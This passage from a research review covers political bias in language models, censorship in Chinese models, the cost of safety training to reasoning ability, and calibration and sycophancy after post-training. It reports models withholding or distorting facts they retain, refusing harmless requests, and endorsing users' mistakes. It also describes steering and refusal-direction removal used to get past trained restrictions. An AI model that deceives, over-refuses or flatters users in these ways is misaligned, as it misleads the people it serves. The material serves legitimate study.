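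*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* takes the stronger position that this bias is inevitable, but it also cites evidence that models lean left on some topics and right on others. That evidence and Gemini's balanced answers are both hard to reconcile with inevitability. Kamal and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that almost any fine-tuning shifts political scores. Fulay and colleagues did not train comparison models on data unrelated to truth, and they leave open whether other training objectives produce more or less bias. A useful control would be to train the same models to prefer the false statements, which should reverse the lean if truth is responsible for it.

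The study also tested only reward models, so it does not show that an assistant trained with them would take left-wing positions. A reward model gives each statement a single score, so a high score could reflect the statement's accuracy, tone or politics. If developers penalised left-leaning or right-leaning answers without separating these factors, they might also penalise accurate claims that happen to be more common on that side.

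To separate neutrality training's effect on factual accuracy from its effect on political stance, researchers would need to measure, before and after training, how well a model distinguishes true from false claims on politically charged subjects and which side it takes on questions of value. Tam, Aldahoul and colleagues, and Fulay and colleagues did not measure the first, so their results cannot show whether neutrality training reduces accuracy.

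*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from equal shares of both. This definition suits a question such as whether taxes should rise. But if one side rejects a well-established fact, such as that human activity is warming the climate, a model may have to understate the evidence to win equal approval.

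## What politically censored models still know

Political censorship is easier to study than political neutrality because it often concerns documented facts, such as who Liu Xiaobo was or what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort such subjects, and researchers outside China can check the models' answers against the historical record.

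Frank calls this a natural experiment, meaning a comparison that researchers can use without having set it up. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to use it. Most earlier tests of hidden knowledge used models that researchers had trained to lie, and those models may behave differently from the ones companies release.

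### Known restrictions and checkable facts

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services did so.

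Pan and Xu compiled 145 questions about topics the Chinese government had suppressed or would prefer to suppress. They drew them from events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked four Chinese models and five American models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time.

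These refusals could simply reflect missing training data. Censors have been deleting material from the Chinese internet for decades, so a model trained on what remains may never have learned about a protest. If that were the cause, the same model should do much better in English, but Pan and Xu found that the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The difference between the two groups of models also shrank on 30 less sensitive subjects, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply more cautious or less capable. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals.

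Training data probably still plays some part. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even Western models avoided forbidden subjects in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* study of Chinese propaganda in an open training dataset and suggested that the effects may extend to American models.

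When a model doesn't give the true version of events, it may have learned a false one from propaganda in pretraining, or it may still know the true one but have learned to censor it in post-training. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence that the same model can state the facts under other conditions.

### Refusals, deflections and false answers

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four recent Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign country and 28.5% of those about the invented place. One of the models, Kimi, laid out a plan for a petition in Canada, but for the same petition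 in China it directed the user to official channels.

The models could evidently do the task, because they did it for other countries. American models showed a smaller gap of the same kind, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. Some of the effect may therefore come from general caution about political activity in a repressive state.

Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four always complied, and they correctly identified 95% of the requests that merely criticised a government as involving no mobilisation. Yet the Chinese models had refused 42% of the requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. The models can therefore represent a distinction that their refusals do not follow consistently. (The classification was in Chinese and the refusals in English,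 so the comparison is not exact.)

Counting refusals can make a model look more open than it is. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about the foreign country fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23% of the Chinese answers deflected the request, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% of the English answers.

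Other answers are wrong. Pan and Xu classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key components of the correct one. This was true of 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' answers and 6% to 10% of the American models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist.

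The ranges overlap, and uncensored models also invent biographies, so an error rate cannot show that a model knew the facts. The answer about Wei Jingsheng is more suggestive because it appeals to official sources to dispute the description. A model with no information about him would have been unlikely to respond that way.

Restrictions can also affect questions with no obvious political content. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

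### What the answers leave out

Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures and counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's model rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them. This evidence is weak because, in English, the models agreed on a criminal accusation for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, and Baidu's model gave shorter answers in general.

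DeepSeek-R1 allows a more direct comparison because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each linked to at least one article that the authorities had suppressed. For 12 topics (1.9%), it returned an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained some of the topic's key terms but the final answer contained none. Neither happened with any of 20 uncensored topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage of 2021.

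The 1.9% is far below the 36% refusal rate that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, but the two studies counted different things. Qiu and colleagues included only replies with no content in the 1.9%. They would probably have counted a polite refusal that followed relevant reasoning in their 11.1%.

The reasoning shows that the model registered the topic, but not that it knew the facts. A model can repeat a question's key terms while knowing nothing about the subject.

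Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the output as what R1 would have answered if it had followed that reasoning. Words such as "objective", "data" and "transparency" often appeared in these expected answers but not in R1's actual answers. "Innovation", a word common in the *People's Daily*, was more frequent in R1's actual answers than in the expected ones for 49 topics and less frequent for 17.

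Censorship may not explain all of the difference in this comparison. The missing words also included "review", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which people use when they comment on a draft. V3 received only the reasoning, so it may sometimes have reviewed that text instead of answering the original question.

### Answers without reasoning

Some models skip the reasoning altogether. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied three smaller models that DeepSeek made by distillation, which trains one model on another's output. These models normally reason at length before they answer. On 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable, they left the reasoning blank 60% to 75% of the time. They did so for at most 5% of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and 3% of harmless ones.

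Cyberey and Evans call blank reasoning "thought suppression". The models left their reasoning blank for nearly every political prompt they refused. For 33% to 44% of the political prompts, depending on the model, they left it blank but still answered. Those answers tended to follow the government's position.

The researchers then found a direction in activation space associated with skipping the reasoning, and steered one of the models away from it. The model, which had originally refused to answer, began to reason again and listed political suppression and government censorship among the reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China. This suggests that it had kept at least some relevant knowledge.

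Another example, about Taiwan, needs more caution. As the steering got stronger, the model moved from the official position to calling the issue complex, and then to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. Taiwan's status is disputed, so the last answer is not a recovered fact, and the strong steering may have imposed it.

Missing reasoning may also be a sign of censorship rather than its cause. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored about the same for honesty with reasoning on and off (42 and 43 out of 100), so a model can evidently reason first and still give a censored answer.

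### From refusing to steering

Frank argues that developers are replacing refusals with slanted answers, which he calls narrative steering (unrelated to steering a model's activations). An AI judge rated answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts). The table gives the results for three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, each tested on 16 pointed questions in Chinese.

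| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose from 6% to 25% and then fell to 0%, though Frank summarises this as only the fall. Slant was already near the top of the scale in the first generation and increased throughout. On matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 Kent State shootings, all the models scored about 1.

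With 16 questions, one answer changes the refusal rate by 6 percentage points, and Frank's own work shows that small samples can be misleading. In a separate comparison of refusals and evasions on Chinese and Western subjects, the model Kimi K2 had a gap of 88 points with 8 questions per group but 9 points with 32. The slant scores are also uncertain because, in another test, a human rater agreed with the same AI judge on only 14 of the 43 answers it classed as evasive.

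Whether or not the trend holds, both Qwen3.5 models would pass an audit that counted refusals, even though both gave heavily slanted answers. Users may also be worse off with slanted answers than with refusals, because after a refusal they at least know that something is missing.

Frank's results also suggest that the models contain more information than their Chinese answers include. GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 political questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong. The facts were therefore in its weights, and the language of the question affected whether the model stated them.

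### Recovering facts with unrelated training

Casademunt and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure how much knowledge censored models retain. They studied two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 8 billion that also processes images. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

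The researchers also needed a list of facts that a good answer could include. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects, answered every question 20 times. They split its answers into individual facts, had a different model verify them, and kept those that appeared at least three times. This left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols used to remember the Tiananmen protests, the list included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of "Tank Man".

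Each model then answered each question 10 times, and an AI judge marked every fact as mentioned, contradicted or absent. On average, answers from Qwen3-32B contained 45% of the facts and answers from the 8-billion-parameter model contained 14%, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The researchers also pooled the 10 answers, counting a fact as mentioned if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. Pooling alone raised Qwen3-32B from 45% to 69%, so this model sometimes states restricted facts without any intervention.

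Next, they fine-tuned both models to be honest, using examples unrelated to the censored subjects. In each example, the assistant either answered honestly despite an instruction to deceive or admitted to an earlier deception. The table shows the pooled results.

| Model | Mentioned | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
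| Qwen3-32B after honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |

The smaller model's score nearly tripled. Training on unrelated examples cannot teach a model the name of a statue in Tiananmen Square, so it must have learned the recovered facts earlier. Casademunt and colleagues also considered whether the knowledge could have come from a Western model that wrote some of the training answers. This is unlikely, because examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better.

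Training on honesty may not explain why the answers became more truthful. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made them more truthful, perhaps because almost any further training weakens the censorship. But fine-tuning on the same chat questions with answers from DeepSeek had the opposite effect. These results make it harder to explain how the training worked, but they do not weaken the evidence for retained knowledge, because none of the datasets contained the missing facts.

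The larger model gained only 8.5 points from honesty training, partly because it had less to gain. Methods that changed only the context of a question, not the model's weights, brought it to 86%. Similar methods worked on much larger models, at best raising DeepSeek-R1 from 26% to 92% and Qwen3.5-397B from 40% to 81%. Retained knowledge is therefore not limited to small models.

Some of the recovered facts could be lucky guesses. A model with no information except that people commemorate a tragedy might well suggest candles, and 10 attempts give it more chances to be right. It would be much less likely to guess "Tank Man". The scoring rule limits the problem, since contradictions count against a fact, but a comparison with facts the models could not have learned would show how much guessing contributes.

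### Censored models as judges of their own answers

If a model still represents the facts, it should be able to recognise that its censored answers are false. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by showing each model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asking whether the answer was accurate. They also asked each model directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate or biased. The table gives the average of each model's accuracy on truthful answers and its accuracy on untruthful ones, so guessing would score 50%.

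| Judge | Answers of Qwen3-32B | Answers of Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, judging the answer as another's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to admit errors | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B scored within 6 points of the uncensored judge and the smaller model within 13, but both were much worse at admitting errors. The smaller model admitted to errors in 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its untruthful ones, yet it flagged 95.5% of the same untruthful answers when they seemed to come from another model. The difference came from whether the question invited a confession, since the model's ability to recognise a false answer was the same in both tests.

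In one respect, this is stronger evidence of belief than a recovered fact, because judging an answer is a different task from writing one. However, a judge can sometimes spot a bad answer without knowing the right one. For example, a model might flag a sentence about the government's constant commitment to protecting Uyghur culture just because it sounds like propaganda. The researchers also left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which made the task easier.

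The linear probes tested for the same knowledge in the models' activations. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on 306 pairs of short conversations about general subjects, none of them censored. In each pair, the assistant made the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. The probes thus learned to distinguish trying to be accurate from trying to be false.

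The transfer to censored answers suggests that the models process these answers somewhat like deliberate falsehoods. But the transfer was uneven. In Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 86% of the untruthful answers but also 43% of the truthful ones. The researchers also chose the layer and the wording of the training instructions partly by how well the probes did on the 10 tuning questions, so the censored subjects had some influence on the result.

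An unsupervised search was less successful. The researchers looked for withheld facts in the features of a sparse autoencoder, but most features only reflected words already in the text. The probes could indicate that an answer was false, but nobody has yet read the missing facts directly from these models' activations.

### Facts that never surfaced

Even after honesty training, the smaller model contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them, and never mentioned another 7%. It may never have learned these facts, may have lost them in post-training, or may still be withholding them. Failure to recover a fact is consistent with all three explanations. An 8-billion-parameter model will also know less than a larger one about any subject, censored or not.

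The overall figures are hard to generalise because of how Casademunt and colleagues chose the questions. They scored refusals as 50 out of 100 for accuracy, which favoured questions that produced falsehoods over ones that the model always refused. They also preferred questions that drew both true and false answers. A true answer already shows that the model has some of the facts, so the test provides less evidence about subjects on which a model never tells the truth. They expect that consistent refusals would be easier to overcome, but they did not build a test from them.

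The list of facts is also limited because it came from GPT-4.1-mini. A Chinese model would get no credit for any details it knew that GPT-4.1-mini did not, and it could score low on an accurate answer that emphasised different facts. The percentages therefore measure agreement with one model's account of each subject, checked by another model, rather than how much the censored model knows.

Casademunt and colleagues did not test the base models, which is the most important gap in their evidence about what fine-tuning changes. Their results show that a great deal of knowledge survived censorship training, but not how much the models had before it. If the base version of the smaller model could supply 75% of the facts, the training left nearly all of its knowledge in place, but if the base version could supply 95%, the training might have destroyed some of it.

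## Whether safety training lowers scores on unrelated tasks

Unlike Casademunt and colleagues, researchers who study the safety tax compare models before and after training, although on tasks that the training did not target, such as maths and coding. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as a difference:

safety tax = average score before safety training − average score after it

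If the score rises, the tax is zero.

Safety training can lower a model's score without making it less able, because the model may refuse questions it could answer. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 harmless questions correctly, and after safety training it refuses 10 and gets 72 right. Its score has dropped by 8 points, but it is still right on 80% of the 90 questions it answered. Even so, the model may have become less able. If it used to get all 10 refused questions wrong, it now fails at least 8 questions that it used to get right. Researchers therefore need to count refusals and compare results on each question before and after training.

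Small differences in scores also need careful interpretation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### From chat models to reasoning models

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an "alignment tax", which might leave aligned models weaker than unaligned ones, to a 2021 study by Amanda Askell and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the tax inevitable and describes later work in which RLHF lowered performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

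Recent research concentrates on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used SFT to update all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in five passes over 1,000 harmful requests and their answers. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every answer consisted of the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the answers included long reasoning about the request first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a maths competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500), and the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

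| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on a thousand short refusals lowered the model's score by 31 points, more than its reasoning training had raised it. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers who add safety training after reasoning training seem to face an unavoidable trade-off. One of their own results fits this poorly, because another model, LIMO32B, lost accuracy without becoming safer. Training it on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

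How much safety training lowers scores is also uncertain. After Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, its MATH500 score fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, less than half the drop that Huang and colleagues found with nearly the same recipe.

### Overwritten weights

One proposed cause is that training every weight on refusals disturbs the weights that the model needs for reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, looked for signs of this in a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They calculated the stable rank of the change in each weight matrix, which indicates how many directions the change is spread over. If s₁ is the strength of the change along its strongest direction, and s₂, s₃ and so on are the strengths along the others, then

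stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁²

A change spread equally over n directions has a stable rank of n. Full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal produced stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. That seems far more than refusal requires, since removing one direction from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stopped nearly all its refusals.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then repeated the training with rank-1 LoRA, which lets each matrix change along only one direction. LoRA made three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in maths, science and coding stayed close to the originals. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on coding and the 8-billion-parameter model a little on AIME, while the smallest model sometimes improved. Both methods used the same one-line refusals, so the difference in scores must come from how the weights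 changed.

Their mathematical analysis suggests when this should work. In a simplified linear model, full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly and forgets the old one. With LoRA, the error on the old task is at most about

C × (rank used − rank needed) / dimension of the old task

where C is the error of a model that has learned nothing, and the dimension is the stable rank of the weights for the old task. If the LoRA update has one rank more than it needs, an ability spread over 100 dimensions loses about 1%, but one spread over 2 dimensions could lose half. Reasoning, if it is complex in this sense, should therefore survive better than simpler skills. LoRA did fail to give a good trade-off in a model trained only to follow instructions, as the theory predicts. But that model had just 1.5 billion parameters, and nobody measured the dimension of either ability.

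A model trained with LoRA can also keep its reasoning ability because the training had no effect. When Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same refusals with a compressed form of LoRA and a learning rate one fifth as high, its reasoning was intact, but its average safety score stayed at 38.3%.

### Unfamiliar text and short refusals

Xie and colleagues propose a different cause. Developers usually take safety examples from other models or from people, and training on this text may pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. To test this, they had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, rewrite the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets in its own words. They kept the original text wherever a rewrite was rambling or included comments on the instructions. They then trained s1.1-7B on the resulting data.

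Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The table shows the percentages afterwards.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
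| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal and over half of it for R1-ACT, with little or no reduction in safety. Xie and colleagues also varied how many of 600 DirectRefusal examples the model had rewritten. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all of them rewritten. In a separate experiment, 600 unrewritten examples gave 16.4% accuracy, so repeated runs can evidently differ by more than 12 points. The gain from rewriting all 600 examples was about three times that difference.

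A reasoning model that rephrases a one-line thought will probably make it longer and more varied, as well as more familiar. The length matters because another proposed cause of the lower scores is that short refusals teach a model to stop reasoning early. Huang and colleagues' comparison supports that explanation, since s1.1-32B lost only 7 points when trained on the long SafeChain examples. But the SafeChain model also ended up refusing much less often, so its smaller loss could simply reflect weaker training.

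R1-ACT is evidence that length isn't the only cause. Its examples include an assessment of the request before the response, yet training on them lowered scores nearly as much as training on one-line refusals. Familiar text also seems to help in Huang and colleagues' results. A DeepSeek reasoning model lost just 1 point on GPQA, or 2 questions out of 198, after training on SafeChain, which came from a related DeepSeek model. Safety again improved little, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the length of the reasoning while keeping its author and the resulting refusal rate the same.

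The limit on answer length also makes Xie and colleagues' scores harder to interpret. They allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering combined, compared with 32,768 in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's tests. Before safety training, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of similar size scored 57.4%. The limit probably cut off many of s1.1-7B's answers. Safety training could therefore have raised or lowered its scores just by changing the length of its reasoning.

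### Wrong answers or refusals

None of these explanations establishes that the models forgot how to do the tasks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that their fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless questions in the coding tests. The standard version of those tests begins the model's answer with a sentence announcing a Python script that solves the problem. They removed this opening sentence because it effectively forced the models to write code. They suspect that the sentence explains why SafeChain reported high coding scores for a fully fine-tuned model. If they are right, that model could still program, because an opening sentence could not have taught it how.

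Refusal probably contributes to the losses in maths too. After training on DirectRefusal, a model's score on MATH500 fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Xie and colleagues found that its answers shared little wording with its earlier ones, which they attribute to its repeated use of phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They do not report how many problems it refused, so it is unclear how many it tried to solve and got wrong.

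They counted refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The original model answered all of them. After training on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, it answered 49.8%, and after training on 10 examples, it answered 51.8%. Those 10 examples also raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model what harm is, so it must have already represented much of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The refusals spread to harmless questions because, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found, a training update on a toxic prompt also strongly affects a model's response to harmless prompts that look similar.

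Safety training can make answers less useful even when the model doesn't refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four models with versions from which they had removed the refusal direction. An AI judge chose the more helpful answer to harmless but sensitive-looking questions in six languages. Safety training reduced most models' helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Differences in refusals explained most of this gap on the hardest set of questions, but little of it on the other two sets. When both versions answered, the judge most often based its preference on how practical and complete the answers were, and less often on accuracy.

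Removing a direction adds no facts to a model, so any correct detail that reappears must already have been available. But the judge, also a language model, may have favoured fuller answers without checking every detail. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, and suggest that lower scores on them reflect side effects such as forgetting. Models trained only on refusals are an exception, since they refused tasks in the coding tests.

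Researchers don't yet know whether safety training makes models lose knowledge of maths and science. They could test this by removing the refusal direction from a fully fine-tuned model, supplying the first line of a solution, or briefly retraining the model on unrelated text. If its scores quickly recovered, the training had mostly blocked access to the ability. If they did not, the training might have damaged the ability itself.

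### How much of the tax is avoidable

Methods that make models similarly safe can lower their scores on unrelated tasks by very different amounts, which is the best reason to doubt that safety training inherently causes a large drop. Sun and colleagues compared several methods on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. It averaged 73.4% on maths, coding and general knowledge before safety training, 68.7% after SFT on STAR-1, and 72.5% after a standard form of reinforcement learning. It averaged 73.8% after their own method, which mixes safety and reasoning tasks and removes the parts of safety updates that conflict with reasoning. On the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the same method lowered the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, only from 86.6% to 85.3%.

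*AdvChain* (2025) reports similarly small changes after training two models on examples of self-correcting reasoning, with no maths or coding score moving by more than 2 points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding text about well-behaved AI during pretraining had only a marginal effect on general abilities. Chance could produce a difference of a point or two on most of these benchmarks, so these studies cannot rule out a small loss. They do show that the 31-point loss in Huang and colleagues' experiment came largely from the training recipe. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that one must fall as the other rises.

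Safety training may unavoidably make models refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Before safety training, one of Sun and colleagues' models refused 4.7% of such requests and answered 51.7% of harmful prompts safely. Their method raised safe answers to 99.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests to 47.7%. When they added harmless examples to the training, safe answers fell to 96.1% and refusals of harmless requests to 22.3%.

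In signal detection terms, if safe answers to harmful prompts count as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms, d′ was about 1.7 before safety training, 2.4 after it and 2.5 with the harmless examples. This is only a rough comparison, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different test sets. Safety training therefore improved the model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, while the harmless examples mostly made it less inclined to refuse. As long as that ability is imperfect, a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests will also refuse some harmless ones, but this is no reason for it to get worse at unrelated tasks such as algebra.

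### Confidence after post-training

A model's accuracy can rise while its calibration gets worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. A model that gives every answer with 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

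OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known early finding, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six newer models on MMLU. It used the probability of each answer option as the model's confidence in that option.

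| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

After instruction tuning, accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points and calibration error by an average of 0.158. The chat format accounted for only 0.027 of the increase in calibration error. The rest appeared even when the tuned models received the same plain prompt as the base models. These results cover instruction tuning as a whole, so they do not show how much of the increase comes from safety training.

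In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering that probability, so pretraining tends to correct the mismatch. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this tendency, because it rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. In one family of Mistral models, the version trained with DPO was badly miscalibrated, while the version trained only with SFT was less so.

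A model can be poorly calibrated and still have the knowledge behind its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented tuned models with the same answer, either as their own or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Presenting it as the user's reduced the calibration error, but this does not show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the error would also fall if overconfident models lowered their confidence in everything.

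## How training in tone, approval or political restriction affects accuracy elsewhere

Refusals explain some of the safety tax, but they cannot explain factual errors that appear after developers train a model only to sound friendlier. Researchers have also found models making more false claims after training on users' approval, and a security company has reported that a politically restricted model writes less secure code when the prompt mentions Tibet. In each case, the training seems to have little to do with the task on which the model does worse.

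### Friendlier models and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o to be warmer. For training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They compared each original model with the version trained on two passes through this data, by which point its warmth had largely levelled off.

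The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. On plain questions, the warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London") and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. A separate analysis put the gap at 7.4 points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it was only 5.2 points. (These averages are well below the increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.)

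The results with wrong suggestions are the most informative about knowledge. If a warm model answers Paris when asked plainly for the capital of France, but London when the user suggests London, it still has the fact. The original models also showed this tendency to endorse a user's mistaken view, called sycophancy, but to a lesser degree.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on what caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school maths problems, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models'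 error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so neither the conversations nor the training settings were enough to cause the decline.

### A neutral control

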